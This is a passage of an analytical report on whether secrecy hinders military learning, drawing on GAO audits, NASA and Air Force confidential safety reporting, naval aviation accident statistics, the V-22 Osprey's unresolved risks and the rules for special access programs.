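The Army did best in the 1995 audit. The Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, runs its lessons program, which began in 1986. In 1995 the center had about 25 analysts, while the Marine Corps program had four people and the joint center three. The Army analysts gathered observations from exercises and operations, looked for trends and sent bulletins across the Army.

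The center's analysts worked on fratricide, or friendly fire. The Army studied friendly fire incidents at its main training center from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents there then fell by more than 50 percent, according to GAO. The attacks were simulated, and GAO did not rule out other causes for the drop. Even so, this is one of the few cases in which an auditor could trace a recorded fault to a remedy and a measured result.

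The setting helped because independent observers and electronic instruments at such centers record what each unit does, so the count of friendly fire incidents does not depend on anyone admitting to one. Each unit also goes through much the same exercise, so results from before and after a change can be compared. A Patriot battery that cancels a mistaken shot during a real deployment has neither independent monitoring nor a standard exercise for comparison.

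The Army had not always done well either. In 1986 GAO reported that the Army had no system for finding the causes of recurring problems. In 1993 GAO found that the Army was good at identifying lessons but did not rank them or track whether training and doctrine changed as a result.

A spokesperson told Defense One that by 2024 the center had roughly 45 analysts, four of whom concentrated on the war in Ukraine (*Is the US military learning enough from Ukraine?*, 2024). The Joint Staff's lessons division had nobody working only on the war. These counts may understate the effort. The Air Force's doctrine center also had no analyst dedicated to Ukraine, but a spokesperson said that everyone there had worked on lessons from the war.

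### Audits since 2024

The Pentagon accepted GAO's 2025 recommendation about the joint database. In May 2025 it reported that European Command, the regional command responsible for the Ukraine training, had revised its instruction on lessons learned. The new version assigned one office to run the database and required subordinate units to use it. GAO's auditors confirmed the change, said it would put the department in a better position to record lessons, and marked the recommendation as implemented. They did not report whether units had started to enter more lessons, so in this report's terms it is still a lesson identified.

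In April 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a broader evaluation of how effectively the department collected lessons from the war in Ukraine and used them in doctrine, planning, training and equipping, Inside Defense reported. The public page for the resulting report, *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations, Insights, and Lessons* (2025), gives only a title, a date and a notice that the report is classified, with no redacted version. Cleared officials may have learned a lot from it, but outsiders can't find out whether the department learns well from Ukraine or has acted on the inspector general's advice.

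GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including four at the Defense Department. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through a common online repository. Defense officials said they were not prepared to do so because department policy did not require them to collect lessons from AI acquisitions. The department agreed to change the policy. The audit covered matters such as data rights and testing requirements in contracts, not failures in use. But a weak testing requirement can let a faulty system into service, and the next office to buy an AI system may copy the contract.

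### What is left for secrecy to explain

The causes that auditors found were mostly mundane: missing software, untrained users, unread instructions, poor labels, small staffs and untested fixes. Any cleared officer could have read many of the lost lessons. The harm that secrecy adds should be measured against these ordinary losses. For example, if 60 of every 100 findings in unclassified programs never led to a lasting fix, compared with 70 in similar secret programs, secrecy would account for ten of the 70 failures. These figures are invented to show the calculation, because no audit provides the real ones.

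Secrecy can still do harm in a military that already loses many lessons without it, because the harm can depend on how that military shares lessons. The F-35 lessons reached other services through people who knew each other, and the rules of a special access program can forbid such conversations. A military that depends on them could then lose nearly all its lessons, while one with an excellent database might lose few.

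The public audits may also understate the role of secrecy. GAO reported publicly on only one of the three subjects in its F-35 audit because the Pentagon classified material on the other two. It also cut sensitive passages from the public version of its Ukraine report, including some of the factors that had hindered the department in assessing the training. If secrecy was among the causes in either case, the evidence might be in what GAO withheld.

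Defenders of the system can fairly reply that auditors find failures more easily than successes. An auditor can count the reports that a unit failed to submit, but not the times when a sergeant warned the next crew and nothing went wrong. Unsolved problems also keep appearing in later reports after permanently fixed ones have dropped out. Officials told GAO in 1995 that leaders heard about the most serious problems at conferences, in meetings and while planning exercises. The Ukraine audit gives the defenders some support. Even with so few entries in the database, the Army had begun to include more trench warfare and drones in its large exercises because of what it learned from training Ukrainians.

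GAO answered in 1995 that the informal approach had not worked well, since the same problems kept coming back. The Air Force's complaint about Somalia is harder to attribute to an auditor's bias, because the Air Force wrote it about itself. Some of the bias also understates the problem. For example, the Navy's rule against duplicate entries hid repeated failures from anyone who tried to count them. The audits are good evidence that the American military often loses lessons for reasons other than secrecy, but they don't show what share of its lessons it loses.

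## Confidential reporting and the argument from candor

If a Patriot crew cancels a mistaken shot and nobody else notices, the Army will learn of the false alarm only if the crew reports it, and the crew may prefer to keep quiet. Supporters of confidential reporting therefore argue that some secrecy helps militaries learn:

1. The people involved in an error know things about it that nobody else can find out.
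2. They will say what they know only if they are safe from punishment.
3. Keeping them safe requires confidentiality.
4. So some secrecy increases learning.

Most evidence on this candor argument comes from aviation. It gives good reason to hide the name of the person who reports an error, but much less reason to hide what investigators learn from the report.

### How NASA's system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but it had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*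 (2026) recounts.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, wanted to collect and share such near misses across the industry. But it also penalizes pilots who break its rules, and it recognized that they would be reluctant to trust it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association. It therefore asked NASA, which cannot penalize pilots, to run the program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works roughly like this:

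1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident, usually online. NASA stamps the report with the time, because a person who broke a rule by accident has ten days to file if they want the FAA to waive the penalty.
2. Two analysts read the report within three days, according to General Aviation News (2019).
3. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, including the names of people and companies.
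4. If the report points to a hazard, NASA can send an alert to an organization able to fix it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, five of them about aircraft or their equipment.
5. NASA publishes selected reports, with identities removed, in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The program excludes accidents and crimes, and the FAA's waiver does not cover deliberate violations. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not check whether the reports are true.

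By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. NASA credits it with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA also says the reports helped shape crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other. These are NASA's claims about its own program, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

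TWA 514 is an odd case to cite for the candor argument, because the first airline already knew about the near miss. The information did not leave the company. Most reporters today also tell their employer. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimated that the system would receive 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting systems. An outside body may still be essential for a private pilot or a worker who distrusts the company, but most reports evidently don't depend on one.

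### The Air Force's version

Many airlines run protected reporting programs called Aviation Safety Action Programs. The Air Force started one in 2009, according to the Air Force Safety Center, and the Marine Corps has a similar program. Anyone who sees a hazard or makes an error can report it through an app or website under the current Air Force rules, with additions from Air Mobility Command (2026), which runs the transport and tanker aircraft.

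Staff remove identifying details. A committee reviews the previous week's reports and sends each problem to an office that can deal with it. Program staff called gatekeepers can contact the reporter for more information but may not pass on the reporter's name without consent. The report and the response then go on a "Scoreboard" that anyone with a military access card can read.

Commanders may not use a report to discipline anyone or downgrade a crew member's qualifications. This protection lapses if the report reveals intentional disregard for safety, criminal activity, forbidden drinking or a breach of security rules, or if it contains a lie. An event that caused damage or injury counts as a mishap, and the report becomes an ordinary statement in the investigation, with no promise of confidentiality.

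When a report is anonymous rather than confidential, investigators may have no way to ask the reporter for more details. Falucho and Rennels (2020), in *Risk Management*, describe a report of a headlamp inside the fuel tank of a C-130 transport. Investigators needed more details, but the reporter had signed as "Donald Duck." They could continue only because the reporter happened to see their request on the Scoreboard and contacted them.

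In another case, the reporter left contact details and complained that software for estimating crew fatigue had not accounted for back-to-back missions. Staff called, got the mission number and found that the software had not linked the two missions. Linking them would have given a more realistic estimate. The staff raised the problem with the office responsible for the software, so the case reached the "lesson identified" stage. Falucho and Rennels do not report whether anyone corrected the software.

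### Whether protection makes people speak

The argument that people will speak only if protected is too strong. The carrier sailors whom Rochlin and colleagues studied reported errors openly because they trusted their superiors not to punish them. A written rule matters more where that trust is missing, but people have to believe it. In 2020 about a third of the Air Force program's reports were anonymous, even though the rules already protected reporters who gave their names.

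The effect of protection on reporting is hard to measure. In its 2025 filing, NASA warned that removing protection would cause "a significant loss of safety data," but did not estimate the loss. The number of reports is a poor guide because it also depends on how much people fly. Reports to the civilian system fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to fewer flights during the pandemic.

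The Air Force has the same difficulty interpreting its own figures. Its transport and tanker crews filed 688 reports in fiscal year 2024 and were on course for about 543 in 2025, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). The article lists fewer flying hours, too much paperwork and doubts about the program's value as possible causes, but says the actual cause is unknown. Reports to a civilian program also dipped in 2025, and its organizers told AIN (2025) that the reason could be safer flying or lower participation.

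A better test would compare reports with an independent count of errors. Suppose flight recorders show 200 badly flown landing approaches in a year, crews report 20 of them, and the service then promises not to punish anyone who reports. If the recorders show 200 again the next year and crews report 80, the promise probably made crews more willing to report. The Air Force already has both kinds of data for some aircraft.

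Protection can also affect what people write. The FAA acknowledges that a pilot who has broken a rule may file a report to look less at fault, though it says this is becoming less common. Such a report may still reveal a hazard the FAA would otherwise have missed, but its account of who did what needs checking.

### Recorders that need nobody's candor

Automatic flight-data monitoring provides some of that checking. The military version, called military flight operations quality assurance, looks for hazards and trends in the data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. An analyst can find a run of badly flown approaches at one airfield even if no pilot mentioned them.

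Recorders also capture things that people misremember or never notice. The FAA observes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded figure. But a recording can show that a pilot descended too early without showing that he had misunderstood the controller. The Air Force therefore allows its analysts to contact the crew, and under its rules only the analyst and the analyst's branch chief may know the reason for the contact.

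The claim that participants know things nobody else can find out is therefore strongest when it concerns their reasons for acting. The same should hold for air defense. A Patriot battery's recorded radar tracks could reveal a wrong label that the crew never noticed, but only the crew could explain why they trusted it.

### What the 2020 commission heard

Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety in 2019 to find out why military aircraft were crashing. Its members visited more than 200 organizations and held meetings where service members could speak without attribution. The commission's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) found that some pilots were reluctant to report physiological episodes, in which a pilot has symptoms in flight such as those of oxygen shortage. They feared that medical attention would lead to closer scrutiny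 or grounding.

The Air Force recorded 718 such episodes in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and the Navy and Marine Corps recorded 699. The commission was confident that others went unreported but could not say how many. Some pilots did not know they had had an episode.

A promise of confidentiality would not remove this fear. A doctor has to know which pilot had the symptoms, and grounding that pilot may be the right decision even though it feels like a penalty to the pilot. The commission's answer was to put sensors on pilots in flight, "akin to a 'black box' for the pilot," so that learning would depend less on what pilots chose to report.

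The commission also found that the services made poor use of what people did report. Safety officials said that the same accidents happened year after year. The services recorded accidents in different ways, and finding everything about a single Army accident could require cross-referencing three documents. A 2017 Pentagon instruction required protected reporting and flight-data monitoring, but nobody enforced it across the department. The council that was supposed to oversee safety did not meet from fiscal year 2010 until July 2018. These problems would have remained even if the people who reported accidents had been better protected.

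Congress has since created a Joint Safety Council, as the commission recommended. The Air Force's reporting app now has channels for the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force, according to the Air Force Safety Center. In 2025 the Pentagon was still working out how to handle near misses and had the research organization CNA study the question. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts on six separate military systems, including one for airdrop equipment failures and another for cranes.

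Sharing with civilian agencies was also incomplete. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a lack of standardized, objective data had made hazards harder to identify, and that separate FAA and Pentagon data systems were partly to blame.

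### Hiding the name and hiding the finding

Aviation programs differ more in who may read the findings than in how they treat names.

| Program | Who may know the person's name | Who may read what the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | NASA's staff, until they remove it | Anyone, for the reports that NASA publishes |
| Air Force safety action program | Program staff, unless the reporter agrees to wider release | Anyone with a military access card |
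| Air Force flight-data monitoring | The analyst and branch chief, if they need to contact the crew | Air Force staff who use the analysis; the law exempts some of the data from public release |
| Military safety investigation | Investigators, and often anyone who follows the news | People briefed under safety privilege |

NASA's system is the clearest evidence that a program can publish what went wrong while keeping the reporter's name secret. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity, and people keep filing reports even though the public can read them.

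The separation is harder after a major accident, when everyone on the base knows who was flying. If investigators find that the pilot misread an instrument because he had not slept, removing his name from the findings does not protect him. The Air Force therefore relies on safety privilege. "Without privilege, we don't quickly get to the root cause of a mishap," its spokeswoman told Air & Space Forces Magazine for the article *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*.

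She may be right about witnesses, but the case for withholding every finding is weaker. Investigators can often report that a valve sticks in cold weather without revealing who told them. Any rule that keeps findings from mechanics also causes some of the harm that candor is supposed to prevent.

An airman who typed secret details of a radar fault into the reporting app could breach information-security rules, which is one of the grounds for losing protection. Secret programs would therefore need their own reporting channel, with staff cleared to read the reports.

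### Whether the protection shields commanders and manufacturers

Critics suspect that the military cites candor to avoid public scrutiny. When the Air Force began asking maintainers to sign nondisclosure agreements, the moderator of a popular Facebook page for airmen suggested that the service was tired of "Congress, Media and the Public demanding answers" about accidents. The crew chief whom Air & Space Forces Magazine interviewed was more positive, saying the briefings could help maintainers see the whole chain of events behind an accident.

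The Air Force-wide ban on punishment covers everyone described in a report, so a commander who unwisely sent out a tired crew gets the same protection as the crew. Air Force rules direct complaints of misconduct to an inspector general. But if staff find such a complaint in an anonymous report, they normally remove the names, including the accused's, before passing it on.

The commission's draft law for the Joint Safety Council would have gone further, making the data the council collected "privileged from disclosure or discovery to any person" unless the Secretary of Defense chose to provide them. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand evidence from the other. The wording covered both a pilot's confession and an engine's temperature readings. An engine will produce the same readings whether or not a court can see them, so the candor argument does not justify hiding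 them. Pilots might object to a recorder whose data could be used against them, but a ban on punishment answers most of that objection.

Defenders reply that the protection covers the report, not the underlying facts. A legal investigator can still examine the wreckage, read maintenance logs and interview the same people. This answer is fair when there is wreckage, but after a near miss the protected report may be the only sign that anything happened, leaving outsiders no reason to investigate.

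When pilots don't report problems, a manufacturer's faults can also go unnoticed. The commission found that many people in military aviation blamed physiological episodes on the pilot rather than the aircraft. Once the services investigated the reported episodes, they could explain almost 94 percent of them. In the T-6 trainer, researchers found problems with a hose in the pilot's oxygen system. The Navy changed how it cleaned the system in 2019, and the Air Force later adopted the same procedure. If every affected pilot had kept quiet to avoid being grounded, it would have taken longer for anyone to suspect the hose.

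## What naval aviation's falling accident rate shows

In 1954, a year after the Korean War ended, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft, about two a day. In the ten fiscal years to September 2025, they averaged about 17 serious aviation accidents a year, including some in which the aircraft landed safely. For most of that time, their safety boards kept witness statements and much of their analysis private. Defenders of secrecy can therefore argue that the two services learned to fly safely without outsiders checking their work.

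### The long fall

Militaries usually state accident rates per 100,000 flight hours, to account for changes in how much they fly. The recent averages below come from Naval Safety Command (2026), the Navy's safety headquarters, and the 2013 figure comes from Navy Times (2015). Years from 2013 on are fiscal years, which start the previous October.

| Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | What the figure covers |
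|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | Navy and Marine Corps, outside combat |
| Early 1950s | Just over 50 | Navy and Marine Corps, "major" accidents |
| 2013 | 0.48 | Navy only, Class A, crewed aircraft |
| 2016–2025 | 1.31 Navy, 2.67 Marine Corps | Class A, including drones |
| 2026, to August 25 | 2.12 Navy, 2.70 Marine Corps | Class A, including drones |

Together, the two services had about 1.6 serious accidents per 100,000 hours in 2016–2025, roughly a thirtieth of the rate in the early 1950s.

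The definition of a serious accident has changed since the 1950s. Accidents were then classed as "major" according to how badly they damaged the aircraft. Today's most serious category, the Class A mishap, involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set threshold. That threshold was $1 million in the 1990s and $2 million by 2014, and it has been $2.5 million since October 2019. Raising it removes accidents from the count, but more expensive parts push some back above it. The Navy's safety center gave more expensive components as one reason for an increase in mishaps between 2019 and 2021, according to FLYING's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise*.

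These changes can't account for most of the fall. In 1945 about half the accidents destroyed the aircraft, and a destroyed aircraft is a Class A mishap whatever it cost. If only half the major accidents of the early 1950s would count as Class A today, the comparable rate then was about 25, and the rate has since fallen about fifteenfold.

### Decks, manuals and engines

The Navy made several large changes between about 1952 and 1961. On the straight decks of older carriers, a landing aircraft that missed the arresting cables ran into a barrier, or over it into parked aircraft. Jets made this worse because they landed faster. The British navy's angled deck pointed the landing strip off to one side, so a pilot who missed the cables could fly off again and make another approach. The first fully converted American carrier, *Shangri-La*, returned to service in January 1955, according to *US Navy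 Crash Stats*, an online discussion. Pilots also got lights that showed whether they were too high or too low on approach.

In the early 1950s, the Navy set up an aviation safety center, which could compare accidents from squadrons that had no contact with each other. Late in the decade, the Navy created replacement training squadrons to teach new pilots to fly a particular aircraft before they joined an operational squadron. Previously, they had often learned in the operational squadron that was about to take the aircraft to sea. The Navy introduced a standard maintenance program in 1959.

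The Navy introduced NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization) in 1961. Before then, squadrons had handled the same emergency in different ways. NATOPS gave each type of aircraft one manual, and the Navy regularly tested crews on it. Anyone who flew the aircraft could propose a correction. This helped the Navy keep a lesson after everyone who remembered the accident had left, because the next crew had to learn the corrected procedure to pass the test.

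Engines improved throughout this period. Early jet engines failed often and were slow to add thrust when a pilot opened the throttle, which was dangerous just before a carrier landing.

### How much was hardware, and how much was secret

These reforms overlapped, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. Hardware clearly mattered. The accident rate had already fallen by more than half when NATOPS began, and the Air Force's rate also fell steeply in the 1950s, although its aircraft did not land on carriers. Defense Department charts in *The Safest Year* (Mehuron, 1997) show that the combined rate for all the services was below 4 by 1984 and reached a record low in 1996.

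*Staggering losses of U.S. Navy & Marine men & planes in 1954*, another online discussion, summarizes a 2011 *Naval War College Review* article that attributed the high losses partly to training, maintenance and personnel practices left over from wartime. The Navy then changed those practices substantially.

Better hardware also depended on learning, because somebody had to see that straight decks were killing people and then pay to rebuild the ships. The Navy had help from the British, who invented the angled deck and the steam catapult and sent a ship to American waters in early 1952 to demonstrate the catapult. An institution closed to its allies would have had to find both ideas for itself.

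Naval aviation was also more open than the argument for secrecy suggests. A pilot's death or a jet crash near a town is hard to hide. The Naval Safety Center's *FY12 Annual Report* included ten years of Class A rates, an analysis of human factors, results from squadron safety surveys and an account of how the Navy solved a type of loss-of-control accident in its Hornet fighters. Naval Safety Command now publishes running totals of accidents, with a line or two on each. In the August 2026 edition, it withheld the location of six of the Navy's 14 aviation mishaps but still gave the date and, in all but one case, the type of aircraft.

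The Navy mainly kept private what witnesses told safety boards and what the boards concluded. Its record is therefore good evidence that safety privilege is compatible with learning. It is much weaker evidence about a special access program, where outsiders may not know that an accident happened. It also can't show that publicity was unnecessary, because the Navy always had some.

### Why a crash teaches more than a mistaken shot

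Flying accidents are unusually well suited both to learning and to letting outsiders check whether anyone has learned. Combat misidentifications, such as a Patriot battery mistaking a jet for a missile, are less suited to these purposes in nearly every way.

| | Flying accident | Combat misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Hundreds of lost aircraft a year in the 1950s | Rarely, and mostly in wartime |
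| How clear the outcome is | There is usually a damaged aircraft | A canceled or missed shot may go unnoticed |
| What to divide by | Flight hours | The number of aircraft that crews and software had to identify, which militaries don't publish |
| Who gets hurt | Usually the crew that made the error | Usually people in another aircraft |

The difference in the last row affects motivation. A pilot who ignores a lesson about landing may die as a result. A missile battery operator has good reason to dread killing a friendly pilot. But an enemy missile that gets through is the greater danger to the operator's own life, so self-preservation favors firing when the operator is unsure.

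The fewer accidents a service has, the longer it takes to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose a service expects 15 serious accidents a year, and each happens independently of the others. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, and its typical distance from the average is the square root of 15, or about 4. Chance alone therefore typically moves the count by about a quarter. In roughly 19 years out of 20, the service will have between 8 and 23 accidents even if its safety hasn't changed. A reform that prevented a fifth of its accidents would lower the expected number to 12, which is well within that range, so one year's count could not show whether the reform had worked.

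The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954. Chance alone would typically shift a count that large by about 28, its square root, which is less than 4 percent of the losses. A reform that saved a fifth of the aircraft would therefore have stood out within a year. Accidents have since become much rarer, which makes further progress harder to measure. Between 2016 and 2025, the combined annual count for the Navy and Marine Corps ranged from 12 to 25. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 4.3, close to the roughly 4.1 that chance alone would produce.

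Improvement is much harder to detect in friendly-fire shootdowns caused by misidentification, because they are rarer. If a weapon shoots down a friendly aircraft once a decade on average, it has a 37 percent chance of going a decade without doing so. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 61 percent, so ten years without a shootdown is weak evidence that anyone fixed the software. To find out, a military has to count something more frequent, such as wrong labels in recorded radar tracks or the simulated friendly fire that the Army measured at its training center.

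### The rise since 2020

Serious accidents have become more common again, though by how much depends on who is counting. Naval Safety Command's August 2026 edition gives these Class A aviation mishaps:

| Fiscal year | Navy | Marine Corps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2021 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| 2022 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| 2023 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2025 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
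| 2026, to August 25 | 14 | 5 | 19 |

The Navy's 2026 rate, 2.12, is about 60 percent above its ten-year average, while the Marine Corps rate is almost exactly average. At its average rate, the Navy would have had between eight and nine mishaps in the hours it flew. Even at that rate, there would be about a 6 percent chance of 14 or more, so the increase is worrying but not conclusive.

The Navy's charts include limits calculated in a similar way, and a rate outside them suggests that the change is probably real. In 2025 the rate of crewed flight mishaps was the highest in 11 years, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025). In *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down*, a naval commentator who writes as CDR Salamander noted that the rate was barely above the upper limit. He wanted figures for each type of aircraft, since a few types could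 be raising the overall rate. When the Navy's crewed mishaps rose from four in 2013 to 14 in 2014, the head of the safety center also cautioned, in Navy Times, that one year does not make a trend.

Accident figures for the whole military show a clearer rise, which is less likely to be due to chance because the counts are larger. PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), an Associated Press story, reported that the Class A rate was 55 percent higher in 2024 than four years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* reported 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the services in 2024, the most since 2018.

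The details are less certain. The Associated Press reported that the Marine Corps rate nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, but the Navy's current table lists three Marine mishaps in each of those years. The Pentagon's figures left out the last two months of fiscal 2024, but that doesn't explain the difference. The two sets of figures probably count different events.

Counts also change after publication. For fiscal 2025, Naval Safety Command's November 2025 edition listed 14 Navy mishaps, while the August 2026 edition and the command's year-end summary (2025) list 12. According to Defense Daily's *GAO*, an earlier GAO audit found that the services' safety centers did not collect standardized mishap data, which made trends hard to analyze.

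Combat also makes mishaps harder to classify. The 2025 list includes an F/A-18 "allegedly struck by friendly fire" in December 2024, but omits another that went overboard while its carrier made an evasive turn, because the Navy classed it as a combat loss. Four of the 14 mishaps initially reported for the year appeared to be related to combat in the Red Sea, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Such an increase may reflect greater danger to crews rather than forgotten lessons.

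### Known risks in the Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a propeller plane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy fly it, and one joint office manages the program. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 people. On December 12, 2025, GAO and Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and maintains the Navy's aircraft, each released a review. Both found that the program had known about serious risks for years without resolving them.

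Seven of 12 Class A Osprey mishaps in four years involved failures of parts that the program office had already identified as risks, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). NAVAIR blamed a lack of technical solutions, funding priorities and insufficient urgency. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft had a median age of about nine years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the program's potentially catastrophic risks had been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft.

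NAVAIR listed 12 open risks that could have catastrophic results and that engineers expected to occur at least once per million flight hours. The Air Current reported that six of these risks had already caused 74 events in flight, and that three of those events were catastrophic. The other 71 were chances to learn without a disaster, but many of them would not appear in a table of Class A mishaps.

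This fits the neglect claim closely, since the office responsible for fixing the risks had written the papers describing them. But neglect doesn't explain everything. In one fault, the clutch between an engine and its rotor gearbox slips and then suddenly grips again, which can make the crew lose control of the aircraft. The program first saw this fault in 2010. It redesigned the clutch, tested for faults and updated its simulators, but it did not fully understand how the part failed. Effective measures came only in 2023, the year after a crash caused by the fault killed five Marines.

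The second fault was in the gears that drive the rotors, which can crack because of impurities in the steel. NAVAIR counted 22 cases of this cracking since 2006, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Air Current found that internal risk assessments had described the danger for more than a decade, but that NAVAIR had not told operators. In November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, and all eight people aboard died.

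GAO's Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* that investigators of that crash found the program office had not shared its earlier gearbox assessments, which limited each service's chance to change its guidance and training. The program adopted more cautious landing criteria only after the crash. Crews could have followed such criteria years earlier, without waiting for new gears, though nobody can know whether that would have saved this crew.

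GAO and NAVAIR did not attribute the gap to classification. The services had separate safety policies and reporting systems, and their Osprey crews held no joint conference on flying and emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. A Marine officer told GAO that people relied on "underground" sharing, and an Air Force officer described depending on friends in other units. The Air Force officer also said that lawyers could get involved in accident investigations, and a Navy officer said that requests for Air Force information had to go through both services' safety headquarters. Rules on protected safety information may therefore have added to the delay, and GAO asked the Pentagon to review its agreements for sharing such information.

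The Osprey operates under the same safety headquarters and standardized manuals as the rest of naval aviation, the system that produced the long fall in accidents. The overall accident rate can be low even if one type of aircraft is dangerous, because that type flies only a small share of the hours. The Osprey's own recent rate is also uncertain. GAO found that serious accidents, a broader category than Class A, occurred in 2023 and 2024 at rates 36 to 88 percent above each service's earlier average. But there were only 18 such accidents, so chance could account for some of the increase. The dated list of open risks is firmer evidence of a failure to learn, and much of it was not public until the reviews came out.

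Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 included no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations, and NAVAIR found that little had come of them. NAVAIR (2025) said that the aircraft was still airworthy under established controls, and that the services were now acting on 32 recommendations, with regular progress reviews. The plan is to fit all the aircraft with gears made from cleaner steel by 2033. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but none had been closed by July 2026.

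## Special access programs and lessons that do not cross between them

Osprey crews could at least call friends in other services. Special access programs forbid such calls between people on different access lists, so secrecy is most likely to stop one part of a military from learning from another in these programs. Researchers also have the most trouble proving it there, because the relevant records are usually secret too.

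### How a program starts

The Department of Defense's current directive allows special access protection in two cases. Either a statute requires it, or the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classification looks insufficient. A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), sets out the steps:

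1. A military department or other defense organization asks the Pentagon's central office for special access programs to open a project.
2. Within 45 days it submits a plan. The plan describes the information in plain language, explains why ordinary controls won't do and proposes conditions for ending the protection.
3. A working group of special access officials from across the department decides where the information belongs. If it resembles something the department already protects, it normally joins an existing program. The deputy secretary of defense must approve a program for anything new and novel.
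4. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver.

The programs form a hierarchy, with broad "umbrellas" at the top, compartments below them and sub-compartments below those. Officials are supposed to group similar information together, and anyone with access to one level normally gets access to everything beneath it. Two radar projects may therefore share a compartment and be open to the same people, but a radar project and a missile project might not.

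### Who gets on the list

A candidate for a special access program needs a Secret or Top Secret clearance, must pass further security checks and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Someone already in the program must also nominate the candidate and explain why he or she needs access. An engineer who has never heard of a program can't ask to read its failure reports, so an insider has to realize that the engineer would benefit from them.

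The 2024 rules distinguish two types of program. Fairly junior officials can grant access to "Joint Force Integration" programs, which the Pentagon wants to share more widely, and they are supposed to consider whether a candidate could help related programs work together. The rules forbid officials to consider this for "Strategic Enabler" programs, where the program manager or a special access office decides who gets access.

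The current directive on special access programs is worded more loosely than the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), which limited access to the minimum number of people "necessary for execution of the program." The current directive still requires access to be kept to a minimum, but says that people with a need to know may see similar information elsewhere in the system.

### How a finding could leave

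Neither 2024 document sets out a procedure specifically for failure reports, so a finding would have to leave by a more general route.

| Route | How it works | Drawback for failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a person in | An insider nominates an engineer from another program | The insider must know whom to nominate |
| Move the information to another program | The organization that owns it makes a case to the working group | The transfer requires a formal proposal, which is a lot of work for one fault |
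| Move it down to ordinary classification | The owner argues that special controls are no longer necessary, and the working group agrees | The fault may reveal something that still needs protection |
| Share it with regional commands | Planners learn of a capability once it might affect operations within 36 months | It reaches war planners, not engineers on other programs |

When a program closes, its files may go into an archive under the old restrictions. The relevant special access offices keep their access and can grant it to others if the files would help current work. But the engineers on the next program would have to know that the archive held something useful.

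A few people can see across programs. Every year the deputy secretary approves a list of posts whose holders get access to the department's entire set of programs, and other officials get "portfolios" that cover many of them. Members of the congressional defense committees may see all programs within their jurisdiction except the waived ones. GAO auditors can get access for specific projects.

These people could notice that two programs had the same fault, but only if both had reported it in enough detail. The working group's duties include collecting best practices, but the department's annual review focuses on whether each program still needs protection and who else should have access. The instruction requires a central repository for access lists and records of secure facilities, but describes no such repository for failures.

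### The A-12 Avenger II

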